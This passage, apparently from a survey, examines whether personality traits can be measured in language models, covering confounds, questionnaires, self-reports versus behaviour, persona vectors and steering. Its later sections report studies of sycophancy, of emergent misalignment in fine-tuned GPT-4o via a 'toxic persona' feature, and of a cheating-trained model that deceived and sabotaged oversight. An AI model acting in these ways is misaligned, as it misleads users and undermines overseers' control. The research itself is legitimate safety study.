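In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 downloadable models text versions of 13 tasks from experimental psychology, such as recalling digits or naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. The first principal component, the weighted combination of task scores with the greatest variance, accounted for 39% of the total variance. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.797, so size explains about 64% of the variance between models on this component. After Hou and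 colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, the first component still accounted for 27%.

Those tasks mainly measure ability, where a link with size is unsurprising, but the same check applies to traits. The correlation between two behaviours *x* and *y* that remains after allowing for a third quantity *z* is

*r*ₓᵧ.𝓏 = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √[(1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)]

Suppose that, across models, asking before deleting and checking payments have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the logarithm of model size. After controlling for size, the correlation between the two behaviours is (0.5 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02. Calling a model "cautious" would then add almost nothing for someone who already knew its size.

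Release date can have a similar effect. It explains 46% of the variance in the "responsible" factor (0.68 squared), so a low score is largely a sign that the model is recent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to carry out tasks tersely rather than in an older conversational style. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Date matters less for the "planful" factor, where it explains about 18% of the variance.

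Related models are also not independent observations. If one developer's training produced ten nearly identical models that were both cautious and flattering, and another's produced ten that were neither, caution and flattery would be almost perfectly correlated across the 20 models. But the evidence would amount to two training recipes that happened to differ in both respects. Zhao and colleagues scored models from only 11 developers. When they repeated their analysis, they left out tasks but never developers, so their results do not show whether the factors would reappear in a new developer's models.

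Hou and colleagues accounted for model families by repeatedly resampling whole families. The congruence of their second factor had a median of 0.94, but the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to almost 1. A factor can therefore look well established in a sample of 54 models and still depend on which families the sample includes. They also tested whether psychologists' groupings of the tasks, such as working memory and cognitive control, helped predict the scores of families left out of the analysis. The groupings reduced prediction error by 3%, which was within the range of chance, and about one in seven random groupings did at least as well.

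### Trait words that go together

Correlations can come from the meanings of words too. People expect a kind person to be patient, and a language model trained on what people write can learn the same expectation. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, measured how closely the two match. They used millions of human ratings of fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave" to calculate which scales tended to go together. They then had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct act out both ends of each scale and recorded the difference in its internal activations. Across 385 scales, the similarities between scales in the human ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with those in the model's activations. Excluding pairs of scales with nearly the same meaning lowered the correlation only to 0.71.

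This is a problem whenever a language model answers a questionnaire or grades another model's conversations. A grader that judges a reply to be kind may also rate it as patient without separate evidence of patience. Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade raised a similar concern about human raters in 1980. The two main dimensions in Qwen's activations were warmth and intellectual competence, so a factor analysis of AI-graded conversations that finds those two may just reflect the grader's expectations.

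This problem affects records of actions less, because a script can check whether an agent deleted a file without using any trait word. The features that Zhao and colleagues used also mostly avoid it, because kinds of move and word counts are not ratings of character.

### Models, personas and altered copies

A factor describes how the individuals in a sample differ, so its meaning depends on what the researchers treat as an individual. A factor computed across models from different developers reflects differences in training, data and size, while one computed across personas played by a single model reflects how that model distinguishes the characters in the prompts.

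*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested models on the Big Five scales. When the models played different personas, the scales had average reliabilities (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.79 to 0.86, about the same as in people. When sampling settings such as temperature varied instead, GPT-4o mini gave almost the same answers every time, and the scales' reliability was about zero. The items were the same in both conditions, and the differences that made the scales look reliable came from the persona prompts.

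*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaced the questionnaire with police scenarios and had models respond as invented officers. Most of the results come from one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Statistical analysis found a consistent structure in the choices, which is useful for judging whether persona prompts have systematic effects. But the personas came from archetypes such as "Enforcer" and "Problem Solver", so the structure may largely reflect differences the researchers wrote into the prompts. The response format also added correlations, because each scenario offered six actions, one for each trait, and choosing one action more often meant choosing some of the others less often.

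The same two behaviours can be related in one population and unrelated in another. In the table of eight models, caution and flattery have a correlation of 0. If someone prompted one of those models to play a nervous new employee, it might both ask more questions and praise the user more. The correlation across a set of nervous and confident personas would then be positive. An operator choosing between models needs the correlation across models, while an operator writing a system prompt needs the one across personas.

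Fine-tuned copies of one model are a third kind of population, and one experiment on deliberately altered models found three factors. Because the copies start from the same weights, differences in size or family can't explain a correlation between behaviours across them. The correlation shows which behaviours tend to change together under further training. It still depends on which alterations the researchers chose to make, just as the factors across personas depend on the prompts.

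### When one behaviour is enough

Kaiser and Müller make covariation part of the definition of a personality trait. Buss and Craik's act counts do not require it. *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality* uses "personality" for repeatable differences and "syndrome" for correlations between behaviours. This distinction is useful because, as in the zebra finches, individual behaviours can be repeatable over the long term even when the correlations between them are not.

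A single narrow tendency can be very informative. Suppose half of a group of models ask before deleting a file in 90% of cases and the other half in 10%. Knowing which half a model belongs to provides 0.53 bits of information about whether it will ask before each new deletion, more than four times as much as the "yielding" label provided about giving in. This holds even if the two halves show no consistent difference in how they handle payments. An operator worried only about deleted files would be better off with the narrow label than with a broad one that predicts ten behaviours weakly.

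An evaluator who wants to use a broad word like "cautious" needs to show that different behaviours vary together. Checking this also helps guard against mistakes in a single test. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, models classified strings of letters and bet either one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 29 always made the smaller bet, which looks like a narrow but very reliable form of caution. The researchers reran the task on 51 models, labelling the bets A and B and trying both assignments. Thirty of the models chose the same letter in at least 90% of bets, whichever amount it stood for. A second measure of caution that did not use the same labels might have exposed the problem without a rerun.

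## Predicting behaviour that was not tested

People usually want a trait label so they can predict untested behaviour. The predictive validity of a trait score is how well it predicts behaviour that was not used to compute it.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers have to choose the questions, the scoring rule and the expected direction of the effect before they look at the behaviour. If they check 88 combinations of model, trait and task, about four will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and a researcher who chooses afterwards can report those four and leave out the rest.

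The predicted behaviour also has to differ from what the questionnaire asked about. Asking a model again, in different words, whether it adds disclaimers only shows that its answers are reliable. The score and the behaviour can also match because the same prompt shaped both, or because the model could still see its questionnaire answers while it did the task.

A forecast is useful only if it beats a simpler one. Researchers can measure the improvement as

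improvement = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ŷ*₀)²

where *y* is what each model did, *ŷ* is the forecast from the trait score and *ŷ*₀ is the simple forecast. Suppose four models give in to pushback in 70%, 60%, 40% and 30% of new conversations. Forecasting the average of 50% for all of them gives squared errors that add up to 1,000. If the trait scores lead to forecasts of 60%, 60%, 40% and 40%, the errors add up to 200, and the improvement is 0.8. But if the first two models are small and the last two large, someone who knows only the sizes could make the same four forecasts. Measured against that baseline, the improvement is zero.

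Finally, the test has to compare the individuals that its user needs to tell apart. Someone choosing between models needs a test that compares models, but many experiments compare runs of one model or characters that it plays.

### How well traits predict behaviour in people

Traits predict human behaviour only modestly too. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20 in people, somewhat less than the 0.30 that Zhao and colleagues report. Stated intentions predict behaviour better. A 2001 meta-analysis by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner found an average correlation of 0.47 between people's intention to do something and whether they did it.

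With two equal groups, as in the "yielding" and "firm" example, a correlation of 0.20 means that one group shows the behaviour 60% of the time and the other 40%, so the label provides about 0.03 bits per case. A correlation of 0.47 provides about 0.17 bits. Intentions have an advantage because the question names the behaviour. A person's stated intention to go to the gym on Thursday predicts whether she will go better than her description of herself as conscientious does, but it is a worse predictor of whether she pays her bills. The benchmark for a language model's broad trait scores should therefore be a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3, not 0.47.

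### Personality that the prompt supplied

The strongest positive result comes from Serapio-García and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They had already shown that a model's Big Five scores correlated with its answers to other questionnaires, for example on creativity and aggression. But one questionnaire might predict another only because both are questionnaires, so they also had four models write social media posts. A separate program, built to estimate people's personality from their writing, rated the posts. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

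The variation came largely from the prompts. Each model played 2,250 characters, each combining one of 50 short self-descriptions with one of 45 personality instructions (nine levels for each of five traits). The instructions used adjectives such as "talkative" and "anxious" with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely". The same instructions preceded the questionnaire and the posts, so a character told to be extremely anxious gave anxious answers and wrote posts full of words like "nervous" and "depressed".

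A shared instruction can produce a correlation of about this size by itself. The instructed level of a trait had an average correlation of 0.77 with the ratings of the posts. For eleven of the twelve models that took the questionnaire under these instructions, its average correlation with the questionnaire scores was at least 0.80. If scores and posts had nothing else in common, one would expect a correlation between them of at least 0.77 × 0.80, or 0.62. (This is only a rough check, because the two figures are rank correlations and cover only the instructions aimed at the trait in question.)

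The result is still useful for predicting whether a prompted role will affect a model's writing. But whoever wrote the prompt already knows what trait level it specifies, so the questionnaire score may add no information. A stricter test would be whether, among characters assigned the same level, those with higher scores also wrote more anxious posts.

The choice of characters also matters. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024), GPT-4's questionnaire data looked fairly human-like when the model played characters from short generic descriptions, but not when it played people described mostly by their demographics.

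### Agreeable answers and unchanged choices

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether self-reports predict choices rather than the tone of a text. (This is not the Han who had agents talk in four settings.) Twelve models took a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation. They then did tasks adapted from psychology:

- deciding how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some cards win points and others lose them;
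- pairing names from different social groups with good or bad words;
- answering factual questions and rating their confidence twice;
- answering a moral dilemma, then answering it again after a user has disagreed.

The expected directions came from research on humans, which found, for example, that more agreeable people conform more. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B did best, with 82% of its links in the human direction, and it was the only model whose confidence interval was entirely above 50%. With twelve models, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would have such an interval by luck.

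The figures for individual models are weaker evidence against traits than they appear. Each comes from 27 runs of the same model with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. If a model described itself as disagreeable and resisted pushback in all 27 runs, this analysis would find no link between the two, because neither varied.

A second experiment avoids this problem by creating variation on purpose. Han and colleagues used three methods to prompt models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply with each method, with standardised coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, but the coefficients for giving in to the user's opinion were only −0.05 to 0.32. Prompts for self-regulation also changed the self-reports but had no reliable effect on behaviour in the card game.

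This seems to conflict with the social media posts, which changed a great deal with the prompt. But writing an agreeable post is close to simply following an instruction to be agreeable. That instruction doesn't cover how to respond when a user disagrees about a moral dilemma, and an agreeable person might well hold firm politely.

### Stated intentions and the next conversation

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, much the same team asked whether Big Five questions were too broad. They used the Theory of Planned Behaviour, in which the psychologist Icek Ajzen explained behaviour by intentions, and intentions by a person's attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they believe they have. Its questions are about a particular act in a particular setting. For example, a model rates a statement about whether it intends to turn over cards carefully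 in this game, rather than "I see myself as someone who is cautious".

Eleven models did four tasks similar to those in the earlier study. For each task, the researchers asked about two policies, such as judging independently and deferring when uncertain. They combined these with 27 settings of temperature, seed and system prompt, which gave 54 observations, and calculated correlations within each model. In one version, the questions and the task were in the same conversation. In the other, the task began in a new conversation with the same settings but no record of the answers.

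| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one version and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to another opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Avoiding stereotyped word pairs | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

(For honesty, the self-report is the model's attitude to the policy. For the other tasks it is the stated intention.)

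Within one conversation, the average over the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. The figure for the Big Five was no higher than 0.07 on any of these tasks, even when the researchers picked the better of two traits for each.

A self-report can predict behaviour in two different ways. One is priming, where the questions and answers become part of the text from which the model computes its next reply. The other is a lasting common cause, such as something in the weights that affects both the self-report and the behaviour. Starting a new conversation removes priming but doesn't change the weights.

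The drop from 0.47 to −0.07 therefore suggests priming for sycophancy, the tendency to give in or flatter. Several models almost never gave in just after answering questions about independent judgement, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time in a new conversation. An evaluator who put the questionnaire and the test in the same conversation could badly underestimate how often users will see this behaviour.

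Most of the correlation for honesty remained, which makes a common cause more plausible, but the pooled figure depends on a few models. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the apparent exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier from one conversation to the next but did not restore the link to behaviour. With personas, the correlation for honesty fell further, to 0.38.

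The surviving correlations could also arise without any differences between individuals, or even between runs, because the researchers scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in the question. Suppose a model always endorses sorting words without bias, never endorses sorting them by first impressions, and then produces the same stereotyped pairs every time. Its behaviour is a poor fit for the policy it endorses and a good fit for the other, so the correlation is strongly negative even though every run is equally biased. When the researchers instead tested whether larger shifts in intention between the two policies went with larger shifts in behaviour, the same-conversation figure changed from −0.59 to 0.16 for stereotypes, from 0.47 to −0.02 for giving in, and from 0.22 to 0.46 for the card game. The card game is therefore the best evidence that stated intentions correspond to choices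 in any detail, but only when the model can see what it said.

The researchers also compared the eleven models with each other, which is the comparison an operator choosing between them would want. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks with the cards, as more neurotic people do, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63. Models with higher openness showed more stereotyping, the reverse of the human pattern, and that relationship was even stronger. With eight such pairs of trait and behaviour and only eleven models, neither result is a safe basis for choosing a model.

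### 25 models and 151 human raters

Contreras's main test was the comparison between models. The 300 questions were about things chatbots do, such as refusing borderline requests or adding unrequested detail, so borrowing traits from human psychology could not explain a failure. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. Contreras found five factors in the answers and named them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They reappeared in the second half of the runs with a congruence of at least 0.957.

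To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that could bring out these tendencies but didn't require them, and collected five replies to each from every model. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the same five qualities, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The average correlation between human and AI ratings was 0.51, so the models did differ in ways that a good self-report could have predicted.

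Individual models' self-descriptions could differ greatly from human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. Self-reported verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words per reply (0.12), and somewhat more strongly with how often a model offered further help (0.35). Models that describe themselves as verbose may therefore tend to add unrequested extras rather than write the longest replies.

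The results also depended on the form of the questions. Of the 300 questions, 240 asked for agreement with a statement and 60 described a situation and asked the model to choose a response. The models' rankings on the same tendencies were unrelated across the two formats (an average correlation of −0.07). If self-reports in one format don't predict self-reports in another, they are unlikely to predict behaviour.

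Twenty-five models are too few to estimate any one of the five correlations precisely. Detecting a true correlation of 0.40 with 80% probability would require nearly 50 models, and detecting one of 0.20 would require about 190. The average correlation across the five factors is more precise, and its upper limit of 0.18 is just below the human figure for broad traits. That figure is arguably too low a benchmark here, because the raters judged the same tendencies that the questions described.

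### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation can also mean that the researchers measured the behaviour badly. Suppose each score is a true value plus random noise. Noise adds to the variance of the scores but, if it is unrelated to everything else, not to their covariance. Since a correlation is a covariance divided by the standard deviations, noise makes it smaller:

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*r*ₓₓ *r*ᵧᵧ)

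The reliabilities of the two measurements, *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ, are the shares of their variance that are not noise. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these reliabilities gives the corrected correlation, which estimates the correlation between error-free measurements.

The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, while the self-reports had a correlation of 0.994 between the two halves of the runs. The square root of the product of these two reliabilities is about 0.56, which is the highest correlation one could expect to observe. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by 0.56 gives a correlation of 0.71, corrected for unreliability.

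| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The correction does not make the evidence any stronger. The 95% interval for the observed verbosity correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, which includes impossible values above 1. The correction also leaves a near-zero correlation close to zero. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable and their correlation with the self-reports was still slightly negative.

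Self-reports of responsiveness would have looked more accurate if AI judges had replaced the human raters. The self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. The difference narrowly passes the usual significance threshold in one of several possible tests. Still, it is a reason not to validate a model's self-description using only other models' ratings.

### Sexism, racism and everyday advice

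Self-reports may be most misleading on subjects where developers train models to say the right thing. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025; EACL 2026), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They compared the scores with how the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people with moral dilemmas.

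Scores on different questionnaires correlated with each other much as they do in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism, for example. But the scores had only weak positive or negative correlations with the matching behaviour, and those for sexism and racism were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet it filled reference letters for women with words about warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate for a senior job.

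If the negative correlation were strong and held up in new models, an evaluator could still use a low racism score as a warning sign, although "racist" would then be a misleading label for a high score. Model size might explain part of the pattern. Jung and colleagues observed that larger models within a family tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but to recommend more unequal neighbourhoods. Larger models may be better both at recognising a question about racism and at using what they know about where people live.

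The study used one task for each questionnaire, and the task sometimes doesn't closely match what the questionnaire asks. For example, one item in the sexism questionnaire claims that women seek power over men, and a model could describe women as warm without agreeing with that claim. The poor correlations may therefore be partly due to the choice of tasks.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to match the two sides more closely. They used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible answers. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each answer was to their own thinking, and their ratings showed which answers appealed to people with particular values and traits. The researchers calculated the probability that each of eight downloadable models assigned to each answer, and used these probabilities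 to rank the values and traits within each model.

For values, the rankings from two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking from the answers. For the Big Five, the rankings from two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.77 with each other, but only 0.26 and 0.11 with the ranking from the answers. The materials could have revealed a link, because people's questionnaire scores helped predict which answers they identified with, even for people whose data the researchers had not used to work out what each answer indicated.

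These correlations describe how traits rank within a model, such as whether openness ranks above agreeableness, rather than how models differ from each other. With only five traits to rank, individual correlations are very unstable. For Qwen3 235B, the ranking from the answers correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from one Big Five questionnaire and at 0.05 with the ranking from the other.

Song and colleagues also offer an explanation for why questionnaires agree with one another. The items often make it obvious which trait they are about, so a model can answer all the items on kindness in the same approving way. When the researchers reworded items to make the trait less obvious, the answers became less consistent. Part of what looks like a stable trait in a questionnaire may therefore be the model's ability to recognise what a question is about.

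### Using one behaviour to predict another

All of these results concern what models say about themselves. A person can be stingy without knowing it, and friends who have watched him avoid paying for dinner may predict his behaviour better than he can. So when a model's self-report fails to predict its behaviour, that is evidence against the questionnaire, and only indirect evidence that the model lacks the trait.

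The guardedness ratings illustrate the difference. Contreras estimated their reliability of 0.62 by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one half and the other. So people's judgments of how guarded a model was in some replies helped to predict judgments of the same model in others, while the model's own description did not help at all. (The halves were not fully independent, since some replies had ratings in both.)

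That still uses a measure of one tendency to predict the same tendency. Zhao and colleagues went a step further by finding regularities in agents' records that persist from one kind of task to another, but these are also the same habits in new settings. A harder test for a word like "yielding" is to score models on how often they abandon a correct answer, then use that score to predict whether they give in to requests to break a rule.

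Behavioural scores could do well in such a test if the two behaviours have a common source. In the earlier example, yielding models gave in to both kinds of request 70% of the time, and firm models 30% of the time. A model's score from fifty conversations about facts would then have a correlation of about 0.95 with its overall rate of rule-breaking and 0.38 with its response to a single new request. If the behaviours had separate causes, both correlations would be near zero. To rule out simpler explanations, researchers would also have to account for model size and test the forecast on developers whose models were not used to fit it.

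Evaluators of language models need questionnaires less than psychologists do. Observing a person's everyday behaviour can take weeks, but running a model through ten conversations takes minutes. In the same example, the share of ten conversations in which a model gives in has a correlation of 0.81 with its underlying rate. A self-report would have to be very accurate to improve on that. Trait scores are more valuable for behaviour that is too rare, too costly or too dangerous to test directly, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records. For such behaviour, an evaluator has to rely on what the model does in safer cases.

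## Internal mechanisms behind character traits

An evaluator who can run a model on her own computers can study its internal computations as well as its behaviour. She can record the numbers the model computes while producing each answer, look for a pattern in them that accompanies caution or flattery, and alter that pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. If traits correspond to such patterns, she might be able to detect a dangerous trait before the model acts on it.

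### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the token's activations, which every layer updates. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on the text. The list can be thought of as a point in space. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, the 2,048 numbers that Qwen 3.5-35B keeps for each token give a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions.

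A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change, such as adding 3 to the first number for every 4 added to the second. Many concepts correspond at least roughly to directions. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a model given the words "Michael Jordan plays" combines the directions for "Michael" and "Jordan" and retrieves one for "plays basketball", which makes "basketball" a likely next word. Researchers who study character have asked whether there are also directions for "altruistic" or "evil".

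### Making a persona vector

The usual recipe comes from *Persona Vectors* by Chen and colleagues (2025). Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed it to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small downloadable model:

1. They had Claude write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping colleagues.
2. They put each dilemma to Qwen with five different instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested.
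3. GPT-4.1-mini rated the altruism of each reply from 0 to 100. They kept a pair of replies only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other one less.
4. They recorded Qwen's activations at one layer and averaged them over all the tokens in a reply.
5. They averaged the results over the altruistic replies and over the self-interested ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.

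The result is the persona vector:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ − (1/*m*) Σ *q*ⱼ

where *p*ᵢ is the activation for one of the *n* replies that show the trait, and *q*ⱼ is the activation for one of the *m* replies that don't. Because both sets of replies answer the same dilemmas, the subtraction should cancel whatever is specific to charity or colleagues.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the altruistic replies have activations (5, 5) and (3, 7), their average is (4, 6). If the self-interested replies have activations (0, 3) and (2, 1), their average is (1, 2). The persona vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 4).

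Researchers use the vector in two ways. Projection measures how far an activation *h* lies along the direction:

*s* = (*h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂) / √(*v*₁² + *v*₂²)

A new reply at (3, 1) has a projection of (9 + 4) / 5, or 2.6. The average projection is 7.2 for altruistic replies and 2.2 for self-interested ones, so the new reply looks self-interested. A reply at (7, −2) also has a projection of 2.6, although it is far from (3, 1), because projection doesn't measure differences at right angles to the vector.

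Steering changes the activation while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

With *α* = 0.5, the reply at (3, 1) moves to (4.5, 3) and its projection rises to 5.1. The remaining layers then use these altered numbers. A negative *α* steers the model away from the trait, and a very large *α*, positive or negative, turns the output into gibberish.

Chen and colleagues made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and in further analyses for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering a model by adding a vector brought out the trait, and subtracting the vector suppressed it, though less reliably. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on narrow datasets, and Beckmann and Butlin report that the vectors predicted how the models' character changed. This is more impressive than the steering,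 because vectors made from prompts predicted changes caused by training. But several vectors shifted together during fine-tuning, so a shift along the "evil" vector is not evidence of a change in that trait alone.

### An actor who can play a miser

The recipe is to have a model play a part and record what changes. A recording of an actor's brain might show how he plays a miser convincingly, but he could still be generous offstage. Similarly, a model that almost never does harm can supply an "evil" vector if it will act evil when asked. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports such vectors in models still in pretraining, before they have a default assistant character. So the existence of a vector shows that the model represents a concept and can act on it, but not whether this model has more of the trait than another.

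A vector can also respond to the tone of a text. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used persona vectors to compare two sets of training texts that asserted the same false facts. The texts written under instructions never to qualify the claim scored higher on sycophancy for every fact. As the paper acknowledges, the vector may have picked up their compliant tone rather than an effect that training on them would have on a model.

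To support a trait ascription, a direction should meet four further conditions:

- **Variation:** activation along it differs between models, or between conversations, when no prompt asks for the trait.
- **Forecasting:** its level predicts behaviour that has not happened yet, and does so better than the prompt alone.
- **Transfer:** steering along it changes the relevant behaviour in situations that researchers did not use to find it.
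- **Selectivity:** steering leaves unrelated behaviour alone.

Variation between models is hard to measure because each model has its own activation space. A projection of 2.6 in Qwen and one of 5.1 in Llama, for example, are not on the same scale. Researchers need a common reference, such as where each model's default assistant falls between the least and most altruistic characters it can play.

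Forecasting also requires a measurement taken before the behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that projections onto an evil vector rose steadily with how evil a fine-tuned model's replies were. But the projections come from those same replies, so they describe the behaviour as it happens. *Neural Transparency* (2025) takes its scores from system prompts, before any conversation, and finds that they rise with the level of the trait written into the prompt, which the prompt's writer already knows.

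### Generous and forgiving players

Sun and Zhang tested transfer by having the steered model play six economic games. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered towards altruism. The vector came from dilemmas about everyday life, so its effect extended well beyond that setting. The model's reasons changed too. It used the word "utility" 1.5 times per reply when steered away from altruism, and 0.02 times when steered equally strongly towards it.

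Steering the model mildly away from altruism made it slightly more selfish, but steering it harder in that direction made it offer more money in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in the model's activations, even though the words are opposites.

As steering with a forgiveness vector increased, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's replies as more forgiving, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In a game where the other player had already betrayed its trust, the steered model talked about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30. The vector was not supposed to produce this behavior, though it could be defended as a sensible kind of forgiveness. Anyone who judged the model by its language would have misjudged how much money it would send.

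The same split appears in other work on steering. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), a direction for agreeableness made the tone warmer but did not consistently produce the helpful commitments an agreeable person would make. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) derived Big Five directions from Llama 3.3 70B's portrayals of 406 fictional characters. The directions were good at separating adjectives for high and low levels of each trait. Steering for extraversion changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, such as "I am the life of the party" or "I don't talk a lot", but had little influence on open-ended writing. This resembles the earlier finding that prompts for agreeableness changed self-reports far more than behaviour.

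*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), however, reports that steering for personality had consistent effects across tasks that test social skills. Steering for agreeableness improved how a model managed anger and slightly impaired its performance on tasks that called for self-assertion. Psychologists would expect both effects, so the second doesn't show that steering changed unrelated behaviour. Researchers should decide which behaviours count as unrelated before they steer, because the answer depends on what the trait is supposed to be.

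### The toxic persona feature

The objection about acting is weaker if nobody asked the model to act. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer becomes malicious much more widely. They started from the change in GPT-4o's activations after such training.

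Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary had 2.1 million directions, which researchers call features or latents. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after the harmful fine-tuning, steered with each of the top thousand, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

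This feature is also somewhat selective. Adding it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model, though, so the "toxic persona" feature is one contributor to the change. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other features become weaker in misaligned models and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour. For many of them, subtracting the feature from the original model caused only limited misbehaviour. The mechanism therefore seems to involve several features, some of which affect behaviour mainly when they are strengthened.

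The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is less surprising because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features by their average increase over nine of the misaligned models. However, they report that comparing a single misaligned model with the original was enough to find the most relevant features.

The feature also gave early warning of harmful training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into otherwise good training data, the feature became clearly more active with as little as 5% bad data. The rate of misaligned answers was still 0% at that point, and rose only in mixtures with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This does not show that the model trained on 5% bad data would have harmed anyone. A model trained to cheat on coding problems comes closer to showing harm. It also scored 0%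 on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

All these differences came from deliberate fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did not show that the feature varies between ordinary released models, or that it predicts which of them will behave worse.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the range of characters a model can play, rather than looking for one trait at a time. They prompted Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to take on 275 roles, including consultant, ghost and bard. Using five prompts per role and 240 questions, they collected 1,200 replies for each role, discarded those that did not fit the role, and averaged the activations from the rest into a vector. They averaged full and partial role-play separately, so some roles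 have two vectors.

They then computed the principal components of the role vectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the roles differ along them. Gemma needed four components to explain 70% of the variance among role vectors, Qwen eight and Llama nineteen. These are small numbers for spaces with thousands of dimensions, but each role vector is an average, which removes most of the variation between individual replies. In ordinary chat, the components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations.

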